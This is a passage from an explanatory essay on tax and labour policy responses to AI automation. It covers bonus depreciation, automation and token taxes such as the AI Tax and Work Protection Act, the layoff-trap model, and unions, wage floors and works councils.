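The Tax Foundation thinks it does. Watson points out in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers* that firms have always deducted wages in the year they pay them, so making them deduct a machine's cost over several years put machines at a disadvantage. Immediate deduction removes that disadvantage and exempts only the return an investment needs to break even. If the $100 machine from the earlier example brought in $200 instead of $110, the government would give up $21 in the first year and collect $42 in the second.

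Watson is right about the corporate income tax. A company that spends $100 on wages or equipment can now deduct it immediately. But Watson leaves out the payroll tax, which applies only to wages. Companies can also borrow more easily to buy equipment, which a lender can repossess, than to pay wages, so the interest deduction favors equipment. And the exemption for break-even investments covers automation that saves firms little money, the kind Acemoglu and Restrepo think hurts workers most.

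The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* argues that labour and capital both face top federal tax rates of about 40 percent, and that the apparent gap between them is mostly "accounting timing". Few clerks pay the top rate, however, and firms save money when they can take deductions sooner. The tax rate on off-the-shelf software fell from 20.2 to 1.8 percent almost entirely because firms could take the same deductions earlier. Cato also notes that the government taxes corporate profits twice, once at the company and again when shareholders receive them, but the Congressional Research Service's figures already include both taxes.

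A better reason to think the tax on labour is lower than 25.5 percent is that workers who pay payroll taxes earn a right to a Social Security pension, so part of the tax works like compulsory saving. Even so, the payroll tax is the largest difference between how the government taxes workers and machines, and Congress could reduce it without changing bonus depreciation. The optimal rates that Acemoglu and colleagues calculate would remove nearly all of it. Congress would then need another way to pay for Social Security and much of Medicare.

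### Whether tax breaks for equipment cost jobs

Using their own model, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by 1.01 percent, because cheaper equipment increased output by enough to outweigh the extra automation. This contradicts the frequent criticism that bonus depreciation pays companies to destroy jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues object instead to the cost of the cuts, which was $162,851 in lost revenue for each job. They estimate that spending the same money on lower taxes on labour would have raised employment by 3.56 percent, at $45,954 a job.

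Studies of what happened after the tax breaks also find more jobs. Bonus depreciation is worth most to industries that buy long-lived assets, since they would otherwise wait longest for their deductions. *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior* (Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, 2019) compares counties with more and less employment in these industries. In Atlantic County, New Jersey, 56 percent of employees worked in them, compared with 16 percent in Hunterdon County, 120 miles away. Between 2002 and 2012, employment was on average 2.1 percent higher in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. The tax break cost between $20,000 and $50,000 per job.

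The Tax Foundation cites this result in *Expensing Leads to More Investment and Higher Employment* as evidence that firms did not use the tax break to replace workers with machines. But the study behind it compares counties, so it can't show whether the country gained jobs overall. If half of the measured gain came from workers moving between counties, the true cost would be $40,000 to $100,000 a job.

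Employment in the counties more exposed to bonus depreciation rose until 2005 but no further, even though the policy led to more new investment between 2008 and 2012 than in its first round. Garrett and colleagues think the later equipment created less work for people. Earnings per worker did not rise at any point.

The evidence from factories is stronger. In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021) used confidential census data to follow individual plants from 1997 to 2011, comparing the third that benefited most from bonus depreciation with the rest. Between the start of the policy and 2011, the first group's capital rose by 7.8 percent and its employment by 9.5 percent, relative to the rest. Employment of production workers, the group machines might be expected to replace, rose by 11.5 percent. Most of the added jobs came from higher output, since lower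 costs let the plants sell more. Average pay fell by 2.7 percent because the plants hired more young and less educated people.

These are relative gains in a shrinking industry. If employment at a typical comparison plant fell from 100 workers to 70, a plant that benefited more would have about 77, or 9.5 percent more. Plants that benefited more may also have taken some of their extra sales from other American factories, although Curtis and colleagues found similar results when they compared whole industries.

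Office workers may have done worse. In *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine‐Task Jobs*, Tuzel and Zhang (2021) used data on occupations and computer purchases to study what happened when states adopted a federal tax break for equipment. Eligible firms immediately bought more equipment and hired more skilled workers. Within two years, they cut jobs made up of routine tasks. The hiring and the cuts roughly cancelled out, leaving no significant change in total employment.

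The factory and office results are compatible. Machine tools need operators, so a factory that buys more of them may hire more production workers. A computer system that processes invoices needs a manager but replaces several clerks. A count of total jobs would not show this change in the kinds of workers employed, and retraining a clerk as a systems manager takes time and money.

The evidence suggests that some people lose their jobs because of bonus depreciation, though it does not show that the tax break has reduced total employment. It also suggests that Congress could have created more jobs with the same money. Over 80 percent of the bonus depreciation that corporations claimed from 2018 to 2022 went to companies making more than $1 billion a year, according to data published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Earlier research found that the tax break mainly increased investment at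 smaller firms, so much of the money probably went to companies that would have bought the equipment anyway.

The studies of counties and factories end by 2012, and their results may not hold for AI. Extra output created jobs in factories because people still had to run the machines. If a program can check any number of insurance claims by itself, an insurer that wins more customers will need more computing power but few more clerks.

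### Treating training like equipment

If Congress wants to keep the tax breaks for equipment, it could offer similar ones for training. Sharfuddin (2025) argues in *A Proactive Response to AI-Driven Job Displacement* that the tax code makes it easier for businesses to invest in machines than in the workers who have to learn to use them. The table of tax rates only partly supports this. Firms can deduct staff training costs immediately, and firm-specific training is taxed at the same rate as software. If the insurer wants to teach Ruth to use its new program, income tax rules give it no reason to buy more software instead.

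The rules are less generous when a worker trains for a different occupation. An employer can generally pay for any amount of training for a worker's current job without adding to her taxable income, but only the first $5,250 a year is exempt if the training prepares her for a new occupation. Suppose the insurer pays $10,000 for Ruth to train as a nurse. Of that, $4,750 counts as wages, and she and the insurer together owe about $1,300 in payroll and income tax on it. The insurer would owe neither tax on $10,000 of software. Workers whose jobs are disappearing are the most likely to need training for a new occupation.

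Watson would let firms deduct all forms of training. To help someone like Ruth, Congress would also have to stop counting the training as part of her pay.

Equal tax treatment might still leave firms spending too little on training, because a trained worker, unlike a machine, can leave for a competitor. Congress already accepts a similar argument for research, which often benefits other firms. It gives companies a tax credit for research as well as an immediate deduction, which is why the tax rate on research is so far below zero. A 10 percent credit for training would take another $1,000 off the cost of Ruth's course. Some employers would claim the credit for courses they had already planned. An insurer that intends to dismiss Ruth would also have little reason to pay the remaining $9,000 to train her for a hospital job.

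## Whether a tax on automation would change the outcome

If taxes treated workers and machines equally, firms would choose whichever cost less. An automation tax, a tax on replacing labour with machines, could lead firms to keep workers even when machines are cheaper. Its supporters need a reason to think that firms would automate too much even under a neutral tax code. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that they would, because people who lose their jobs buy less and the firm that dismissed them bears only a small part of the lost sales.

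### Ten firms and their customers

Suppose an industry has ten firms. Each pays its workers 100 and could save 30 by replacing them with an AI program that costs 70. Suppose also that laid-off workers would find no other jobs. Workers spend half their pay on the industry's products, so each firm's layoffs would reduce the industry's sales by 50, or 5 per firm.

A firm that automates saves 30 and loses 5 from its own layoffs, so it gains 25 whatever the other nine firms do. All ten therefore automate. Each then also loses 45 from the others' layoffs, which leaves it 20 worse off than if nobody had automated. A firm that held back alone would lose 45 and save nothing, so managers who foresaw all this would still automate. They couldn't solve the problem by promising each other to hold back, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

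Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate the tax that would make each firm pay for the sales it costs its rivals:

tax = ℓ × (1 − 1/N)

Here ℓ is what the industry loses in sales when one firm automates, and N is the number of firms. In the example the tax is 50 × (1 − 1/10) = 45. A firm that automated would lose 20 (30 − 5 − 45), so none would automate. Any tax above 25 would have the same effect, because these firms automate either everything or nothing. The exact rate matters in the full model, where each further task is harder to automate and some automation is worthwhile.

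In one illustration of the full model, AI costs 30 percent of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 percent of their lost income. Replacing a worker who earns 100 then saves the employer 70 and reduces the industry's sales by 35. Some automation raises the industry's total profits, but many competing firms would automate twice as much as is best for them as a group. A monopolist would stop at the level that is best for the industry, because it would bear all the lost sales itself.

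### Why other policies leave the incentive in place

The table shows the effects of several policies in the ten-firm example. The last column compares each firm's position with its position before the policy and any automation.

| Policy | A firm's gain from automating | Each firm's position if all automate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25 | −20 |
| Basic income that adds 20 to each firm's sales | 25 | 0 |
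| Profit tax of 40 percent | 15 | −12 |
| Retraining that restores 60 percent of lost pay | 28 | +10 |
| Automation tax of 45 | −20 | None automates |

A basic income goes to everyone, so it raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates. A profit tax takes only part of the firm's gain from automating. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that neither policy changes how much firms automate.

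Retraining works differently, because workers who find new jobs start spending again. In the full model, it narrows the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them, but closes it only if workers recover all their lost income. In the ten-firm example, the firms are better off automating once workers recover more than 40 percent of their pay, although many of their former workers are still poorer. The firms would also be better off if the AI program cost 40 instead of 70, because each would save 60 and lose 50. The severe form of the trap, in which owners lose as well as workers, therefore requires AI that saves little compared with the spending it destroys.

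The result depends heavily on how slowly people find new work. In the past, workers who lost their jobs typically took a lasting pay cut of about 15 percent. If that pay cut were the only loss, each firm's layoffs would reduce sales by 7.5 instead of 50, and the formula would give a tax of about 7. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are more worried about the period before people find work, and about AI displacing workers faster than other employers can hire them.

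The model also assumes that nobody replaces the lost spending. If the Federal Reserve cut interest rates or Congress spent more whenever layoffs rose, sales might not fall at all. Owners might also replace some of it by spending or investing their savings in other industries, which would create jobs. The model has only one industry, and in its basic form owners spend nothing there. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that including other industries would make the problem worse, since laid-off workers cut back on everything they buy. Both effects are plausible, and the model can't show which is larger.

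Another weakness is that the calculation of the total loss leaves out the gain to customers who still have an income. In the basic model, firms produce as much as before, so when spending falls, prices fall too, and these customers get the same goods for less.

If the trap were operating, an industry's profits should fall while its firms lay off large numbers of people. Ordinary cost-cutting normally raises profits, at least at first. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say layoffs have not reached the scale this test requires, and they describe their result as a vulnerability in the economy rather than a crisis already under way.

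### How high the tax should be

Economists usually advise governments not to tax the things firms use in production, because such taxes make the country produce less with the same resources. They recommend taxing people's incomes instead. Jackson and Kanik reach this conclusion about AI, using a model in which taxes on products reduce output but taxes on wages don't.

The case for taxing automation is that income tax can't always target the people whose pay automation reduces. Two people who earn $45,000 pay the same tax even if a machine is about to reduce the pay of only one of them. Three well-known papers examine whether a tax on machines could help, but they cover industrial robots and earlier automation, so their figures may not hold for current AI.

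In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found that a government should tax robots while people who trained for routine jobs and can't switch occupations are still working. The best tax falls to zero once those people retire, because younger people can choose their occupations knowing what robots can do. By this reasoning, an AI tax would protect Ruth, the claims clerk, until she retired, but it would not preserve claims checking as a career for younger people.

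According to Uwe Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023), a robot tax also raises the pay of routine workers relative to other workers, so the government needs to redistribute less through income tax, which discourages work. The best policy can be a tax or a subsidy, depending on which wages robots affect. For the United States, Thuemmel found that a tax was best, but its benefits were small and became negligible as robots got cheaper.

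In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning used evidence on how robots had affected wages at different income levels to estimate that the best tax would be between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value. They also showed that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality keeps rising.

The layoff trap implies far higher rates than Costinot and Werning's. In the ten-firm example, the tax is 45 on a program that costs 70, or 64 percent. In the illustration with many competitors, the tax would be about 35 on AI that costs 30, which would more than double its price. The rates differ because Costinot and Werning want to reduce inequality with as little lost output as possible, while Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want to stop firms from reducing each other's sales. A legislator who doubts that lost sales will be a serious problem has little reason to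 go much above Costinot and Werning's figures.

### South Korea's tax credit

No country has tested anything close to the higher rates. South Korea only reduced a subsidy for automation in 2017, though journalists often call this change the first robot tax. Companies had been able to subtract 3 to 7 percent of the cost of automation equipment from their tax bills, depending on their size. The government cut this credit by up to two percentage points, so a $100,000 robot became at most $2,000 more expensive.

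*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) cites a study suggesting that the policy may be a cost-effective way to create jobs. The policy did not stop Korean factories from automating. According to the International Federation of Robotics, they had about 700 robots per 10,000 employees in 2017 and about 1,000 in 2022, the most in the world. They might have installed even more without the policy, but a 2 percent price change was unlikely to make much difference.

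### The AI tax bill in Congress

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the House on August 6 with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. It would tax large AI companies on their tokens, the short pieces of text or data that AI models process, or on their AI revenue. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a website that tracks legislation, gives the starting rates as 2 percent of the market value of the tokens a company processes and 3 percent of its AI sales. The company would pay whichever amount was larger. A company that sold $1 billion of AI services and processed tokens worth $1 billion would owe $30 million. If it sold the same tokens for $500 million as part of a cheap subscription, it would owe $20 million.

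These rates would apply while U-4, a broad measure of unemployment, was at or below 5 percent, and would rise with U-4 above that level. U-4 also counts people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none for them, which makes it a better trigger than the ordinary unemployment rate. But it doesn't separate layoffs caused by AI from any others, so in a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis, the tax on AI would go up even if AI had nothing to do with the lost jobs. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax only in extraordinary national emergencies.

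The revenue would pay for a Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor, which would give grants to states, cities, schools, nonprofits and others to hire people in fields such as child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would be full-time, with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the money each year could go to training. Casar said in a *New York Times* interview, reposted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, that relying on training alone during mass unemployment would be like "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic".

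The bill went to the House committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means. By August 20 it had three co-sponsors, all Democrats. PRIA lists no roll-call votes on it. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

At the starting rates, the tax would hardly affect a firm's decision to automate. If Ruth's insurer pays $5 to have her check a form and $4 a form for its program, a 3 percent tax adds at most 12 cents to the program's cost. The rate would have to exceed 25 percent to make Ruth cheaper, or 900 percent if the program cost 50 cents a form.

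The tax might do more good through the jobs it funds, but at first there would be few of them. A 3 percent tax on $100 billion of AI sales would raise $3 billion. If each job cost $75,000 a year including benefits, that would pay for 40,000 jobs. A one-percentage-point rise in the unemployment rate puts about 1.7 million people out of work. Offsetting that would require a much higher tax rate or far larger AI sales.

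In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (May 2026), Casar argued that the tax should both slow job losses and pay for new jobs. These aims partly conflict, because a tax high enough to stop most automation would lead firms to buy less AI and so raise little money. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, criticize lawmakers more generally for choosing among AI taxes before deciding what they want a tax to achieve.

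Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, planned a tax on AI companies' revenue to fund retraining and jobs for displaced workers (Axios, *Schatz plots AI jobs bills*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, collected as shares for the public (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). The Sanders tax would not depend on how much AI anyone used afterwards, so it would not change the insurer's decision about Ruth.

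### What counts as a token, and who pays

A tax on AI usage has one practical advantage over a tax on profits, which is that unprofitable companies would also pay it. Ramzanali, who has publicly supported Casar's bill, points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. These companies do have sales, and they already count tokens to bill their business customers.

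Critics doubt that governments can define what they are taxing. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, asked "What counts as one robot?" and how anyone could identify one token when digital things can be divided endlessly. Token counts are inconsistent because each company decides how its models split up text, and the same sentence can contain more tokens in one language than in another. Under a fixed tax per token, a company could redesign its system to use fewer, longer tokens and pay less for the same work. The tax would also become a larger share of the price as AI got cheaper. A charge of $1 per million tokens is 10 percent of a $10 price but 100 percent of a $1 price.

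A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids both problems. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose one that builds on the way AI companies already bill for usage, with separate rates for different families of models. AI companies could still misreport their usage, so Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies whose computers run the models to check it. If the cloud company couldn't verify the count from outside, it would apply a standard rate based on average usage, and if that failed too, it would inspect the system directly. This check is weaker for companies such as Google that run their own models on their own computers, because they would in effect be auditing themselves.

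Casar's bill partly addresses Holtz-Eakin's objection by taxing revenue too, so companies could not escape the tax just by redefining a token. It also covers some deals between related companies, which makes it harder to hide sales by charging a subsidiary too little. But officials would still have to separate AI sales from other sales. If an accounting program costs $100 a month and includes an AI assistant, its maker will prefer to attribute most of the $100 to ordinary software. The tax on the market value of tokens would recover some of the tax avoided this way, if officials could estimate that value.

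Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to tax. If Ruth's insurer ran one on its own servers, it would buy no tokens. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) says that under the bill, a company that uses such a model to reduce workforce costs would owe the tax itself. The insurer could say that it installed the model to settle claims faster and dismissed Ruth in an unrelated reorganization. Officials would then have to determine the insurer's motives, which taxing tokens was supposed to make unnecessary.

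A tax on layoffs, another option on Ramzanali's list, would not require anyone to define AI. But firms could avoid it by hiring fewer people instead of dismissing workers, and the fall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI since 2022 has come mainly from reduced hiring.

### Lost productivity

The broader economic objection is that taxing AI makes the country poorer. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that taxing AI's computing power could slow innovation and reduce productivity gains. In *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu of the Tax Foundation rejects targeted AI taxes in favour of broad consumption taxes, along with reforms to unemployment insurance and the tax treatment of training.

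Some economists would therefore tax AI only when people use it for personal purposes. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Future tax policy*, want governments to distinguish AI services for consumers from investments that help firms produce. (Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic.) In an example from an article reposted by TaxProf Blog, a person who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter would pay the tax, while one who uses it for an advertising campaign wouldn't.

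Irwin and colleagues adopt the same exemption for business use, but the exemption defeats one of their reasons for an AI tax, which is to stop the tax system from favouring AI over workers. Ruth's insurer uses its program to produce insurance, so it would not pay the tax. A tax on personal uses of AI, such as writing love letters, could help replace lost government revenue, but it would not make any employer keep a clerk. To influence automation through an AI tax, legislators have to tax business use and accept some lost output.

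Casar accepts this, calling slower adoption "a feature as much as a bug" because it gives workers more time to adapt. A low tax would reduce output only slightly and save few jobs, because a 3 percent tax prevents only automation that would have saved a firm less than 3 percent of the price of the AI.

A higher tax would be more costly, partly because it would also apply to AI that helps people work. In recent US figures, firms using AI are about four times as likely to use it to assist workers as to replace tasks. A 30 percent tax might save Ruth's job, but it would also make AI more expensive for a nurse who uses it to check a diagnosis.

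In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, suggests a way to soften this effect. The government would start with a low token tax and raise it gradually as it learned from experience. It could also give firms a tax credit for training workers, possibly usable only against their token tax. A firm could claim a third of the credit for each year the worker stayed employed, even at another company. If the insurer earned a $9,000 credit by training Ruth as a nurse, it would receive $3,000 after each of her first three years at a hospital. The credit would give the insurer a reason to train her for a job elsewhere, which the current tax code does not.

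### Work that moves abroad

A tax in one country may also push automation into others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their model has no foreign competitors. They suggest international coordination or a border adjustment, which would put a matching tax on imports, as some governments do for carbon emissions.

How easily firms could avoid the tax by moving abroad depends on where the government collects it. If it taxed data centres, AI companies could build them in another country and serve the same customers. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing AI where people use it, so companies could not avoid the tax by moving their servers. American firms could still buy from foreign AI companies. Rajan notes that governments find payments to these companies harder to track, but he thinks they could solve this problem.

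It would be harder to stop firms from moving the work itself. Ruth's insurer could send its claim forms to a contractor in another country, which would check them with AI and send back the decisions, so the insurer would be buying claims handling rather than tokens. To apply a border adjustment, US officials would have to know how much AI the contractor had used, and the contractor would have little reason to tell them. Customs officers can at least estimate the emissions from making a tonne of steel, but the same claims decisions could come from AI or from a hundred clerks.

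At 3 percent, few firms would move work abroad just to avoid the tax. At the rates needed to save Ruth's job, many office employers would at least consider it, and her job could disappear from Ohio without the government collecting anything. Casar addresses a related worry, that the tax would make American companies less competitive with China, by saying the United States should not join "a race to the bottom". That is a reason to accept some economic cost, but it doesn't keep the work in the country. High rates would probably be easier to sustain on work that has to happen near the customer, such as running a warehouse or driving a taxi, than on the office work that AI can do most easily.

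## Unions, wage floors, dismissal rules and bans on replacement

An automation tax raises the price of a program but lets the employer decide how to respond. Labour law can restrict that decision by giving workers a say in how a firm uses a program, setting minimum pay, making dismissal expensive, or reserving a task for people.

Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute argued in 2024 that the real threat is employers' power over workers, and that the debate about AI mostly distracts from it. In their view, technology largely determines how fast an economy grows, while laws and institutions determine who gets the gains. In a May 2026 webinar, the institute described its alarm about AI as "pretty low", at least until evidence proves otherwise.

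### What bargaining power can and can't do

Economists who blame technology for low pay usually assume that employers compete hard for workers. An employer that paid slightly less than its rivals would lose its staff, so each kind of work would have a single wage. Bivens and Zipperer think few jobs work this way. Changing jobs means searching, rearranging child care and often switching health insurance, so people accept less pay than their work is worth.

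Suppose an hour of Ruth's work is worth $40 to the insurer that employs her, and she would quit only if it paid her less than $26. She keeps her job at any wage in between. If she now earns $30, a union contract could raise her wage to $36 and the insurer would still gain from employing her. Bivens and Zipperer use this range to explain why many studies find that large minimum wage increases have no significant effect on employment.

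Employers with more bargaining power than their workers can use technology to keep pay low. Trucking companies first fitted trucks with electronic recorders to check that drivers rested. The recorders' makers now advertise them as a way to pay drivers only for time spent moving cargo. The same recorders could prove that a driver had queued for six hours at a port, but companies often don't pay for that time. Bivens and Zipperer attribute this to the decline of trucking unions since deregulation began in the 1970s, because the recorders could serve drivers as well as they serve employers.

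Their argument is weaker when a program can do the whole task. If the insurer can have forms checked for $4 each, and Ruth checks six an hour, it has no reason to pay her more than $24 an hour to check them. She won't accept less than $26, so no wage suits both of them, however strong her bargaining position. A union could still help by negotiating limits on the program's use, or money for the people it replaces. Bivens and Zipperer seem to recognize this. When the webinar turned to what should happen if AI caused unprecedented job loss, they answered that "Ownership has to be redistributed".

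So far they see little sign of such a loss. In the Economic Policy Institute's *AI* (2026), a series of posts, Elise Gould and Joe Fast compare young college graduates with young workers who have no degree. On an index of AI exposure where the average occupation scores zero, the graduates' jobs score 1.00 and the others' jobs score −0.61. Unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the previous two to three years, which Gould and Fast take as evidence that AI is probably not the cause. The test is crude, because something else could have hurt workers without degrees while AI hurt graduates, and because graduates who settle for worse jobs don't count as unemployed.

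### The laws the institute blames

Congress has left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour since 2009, and inflation has cut its value by about a third. In 2019, the House passed a bill to raise it to $15, but the Senate never voted on it.

Union law has a similar history. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects workers who organize a union, but an employer that illegally fires an organizer pays no fine. It usually owes back pay, minus whatever the worker earned elsewhere. A 1978 bill to toughen these penalties passed the House and won 58 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. The PRO Act, which would introduce fines, passed the House in 2020 and 2021 but not the Senate. Mishel and Bivens's study of the gap between productivity and pay, also from the Economic Policy Institute, adds weaker overtime rules, agreements that bar people from joining a competitor, and contracts that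 send workers' complaints to private arbitration instead of court.

These are fair examples of choices by legislators, who had specific bills in front of them, one of which failed by two votes. It is harder to say what the bills would have done for workers facing AI, since only about 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union and a new law would take years to raise that figure much. Amazon workers on Staten Island voted to unionize in 2022 and still had no contract more than two years later.

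The Economic Policy Institute mostly opposes writing labour laws specifically for AI. In its paper *Federal AI legislation*, Oakford, Bivens and McNicholas warn that Congress would end up responding to each new tool as employers changed their methods. They cite the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, for which members of Congress considered listing the arrangements employers might use to avoid the act, such as piece work, but chose a broad definition of employment instead.

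Oakford and colleagues apply the same reasoning to bills that would make employers disclose how they use AI. A warehouse worker gains little from learning how a program sets her quota if her employer can fire her for objecting to it. They therefore want disclosures to go into a public register, where unions and researchers could use them. They make an exception for AI rules that remove an obstacle to organizing. One bill they praise would limit employers' ability to fire warehouse workers for missing undisclosed quotas. A Kentucky worker alleged that Amazon had used missed targets as a pretext to punish him for leading a union campaign.

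### The same technology in different countries

If institutions matter as much as the institute thinks, the same machines should have different effects in countries with different laws. Bivens and Zipperer compare the share of 25- to 64-year-olds with a high-school education but no degree who have a job:

| Country | 2000 | 2011 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 76.7% | 67.1% | 70.6% |
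| Germany | 70.4% | 77.6% | 82.7% |
| Britain | 81.1% | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| Canada | 76.0% | 74.2% | 75.7% |
| France | 75.2% | 73.7% | 74.2% |
| Italy | 71.2% | 72.0% | 72.3% |

All six countries had access to the same computers and robots, so technology alone can't explain why the US rate fell by 6 points while Germany's rose by 12. But the figures don't show that stronger protection for workers caused the difference. Most of the American fall came before 2011, in a decade that included the surge in Chinese imports and a severe recession. Germany's rise followed reforms between 2003 and 2005 that cut benefits for the long-term unemployed, which the institute would normally count as weakening workers' position.

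Studies of industrial robots offer a closer comparison. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Local economic trouble might itself lead firms to buy robots, so they predicted each area's robot use from its mix of industries and how fast those industries had adopted robots in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly three jobs per robot, and lowered wages by about 0.4 percent.

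In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and colleagues used a similar method to study Germany from 1994 to 2014. Each robot eliminated about two factory jobs, but service businesses added about as many, and total employment did not fall. Robots did not make existing factory workers more likely to lose their jobs, and many of these workers moved to different work for the same employer. Factory employment fell because firms hired fewer young people.

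Germany did not avoid job losses by using fewer robots. In 2014 it had 7.6 per thousand workers, compared with 1.6 in the United States. German labour law and unions are a plausible reason for the difference, since they make it expensive to dismiss people and give managers a reason to find them other work. But the countries differ in several other ways:

- German carmakers export much of what they make. If robots helped them win foreign customers, some of the lost jobs may have been in other countries.
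- Germany builds many of the robots it uses, so automation also creates work for its machine makers.
- Its workforce is older. Acemoglu and Restrepo found in *Demographics and Automation* (2022) that ageing countries adopt more robots, and some German robots probably did work for which employers couldn't find people.
- German apprenticeships give factory workers broad skills, which makes it easier to move them to another job in the plant. This is an institution too, but a union or a dismissal rule wouldn't create it.

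The German results also count against the stronger version of the institute's claim. Robots lowered pay for many machine operators and raised it for managers and engineers, and labour's share of income fell in the areas with the most robots. German institutions may have protected workers' jobs, but they did not stop the gains from going mainly to others.

### Works councils and unions

German workers influence technology partly through works councils, which employees can elect in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. A council can't stop an employer from buying a robot, but it can block software that monitors employees until the two sides agree on how to use it. Since 2021 it has also been able to bring in an AI expert at the employer's expense. If a company with more than 20 employees plans a major change that would harm them, it has to negotiate a compensation plan with the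 council, and an arbitration panel can impose one if the two sides fail to agree. Under these rules, Ruth's insurer could still have bought the program, but it would have had to discuss moving her to disputed claims and probably pay her something if it dismissed her. Fewer than half of German private-sector employees have a works council, however, so councils can explain only part of the country's experience.

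Giving workers a minority of votes on a company's board doesn't seem to reduce investment, though managers often worry that workers with a say will block new equipment. It also doesn't seem to do much for workers' pay. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, tested this using a change in German law. Until August 1994, new stock corporations had to reserve a third of supervisory board seats for workers. After that, those with fewer than 500 employees did not. The firms with worker directors ended up with more machinery and buildings than those without, and paid about the same wages.

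American unions have to win such influence through contracts. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America got film and television studios to agree not to use AI to undermine writers' credit for their work, while letting writers use it as a tool. The contract protects that credit but doesn't require studios to commission as many scripts as before. Nurses have less control over the tools they use. In a 2024 union survey that Oakford and colleagues cite, between 30 and 40 percent of nurses whose employers used AI could not override certain assessments it made of their patients.

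A contract that binds only one insurer also puts that insurer at a disadvantage against competitors that replace their clerks. Ramamurti's *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* suggests bargaining over AI across a whole industry. The model is California's Fast Food Council, which includes both workers and employers and can set binding standards. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* suggests that states regulate employers' use of AI directly, for example by banning excessive surveillance. Industry-wide rules would work best for services that have to be local, because a council of Ohio insurers and clerks could not bind a contractor in another country.

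### When protection speeds up automation

Anything that raises the cost of employing workers gives employers more reason to automate. If Ruth handles six forms an hour and a program costs $5.50 a form, the program is cheaper only if she costs more than $33 an hour. The insurer keeps her at $30, but at the $36 her union might win, it buys the program, even though it could have afforded the raise if it had no cheaper alternative.

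In *People versus Machines* (2018), Grace Lordan and David Neumark studied how minimum wage increases affected jobs that were easy to automate, using US data from 1980 to 2015. When a state raised its minimum wage by $1, the share of low-skilled workers' jobs that were easy to automate fell by about 0.4 percentage points. Low-skilled workers in such jobs became more likely to be out of work later, and older ones in manufacturing did especially badly. Lordan and Neumark also found some evidence that higher-skilled workers gained.

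When the minimum wage rises, some employers may automate while others raise pay, so evidence of automation doesn't show that total employment falls. In a 2019 study of 138 state minimum-wage increases, Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube, Attila Lindner and Ben Zipperer found that the number of jobs paying less than the new minimum fell, while the number paying just above it rose by about as much. Economists still disagree about the effects of the $20 minimum that California set for fast-food chains in April 2024. Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer estimated that it reduced employment by about 18,000 jobs, roughly 3.2 percent of the industry's total, whereas researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found no loss.

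The argument may soon matter less for office work than for restaurants. If the program's price fell to 50 cents a form, it would be cheaper than any clerk who cost more than $3 an hour. Keeping the minimum wage low or union demands modest would not then save the clerk's job.

The best-known case of a protective law that led to mechanization is in farming. Under the Bracero programme, which began in 1942, Mexican men came to the United States for seasonal farm work, nearly half a million a year at its height. Congress let the programme expire at the end of 1964, partly because supporters of ending it expected growers to hire Americans at higher wages. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018), Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel compared states that had relied heavily on these workers with states that had used few or none. Farm wages rose no faster in the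 states that lost the most workers, and the number of Americans employed on farms there did not increase.

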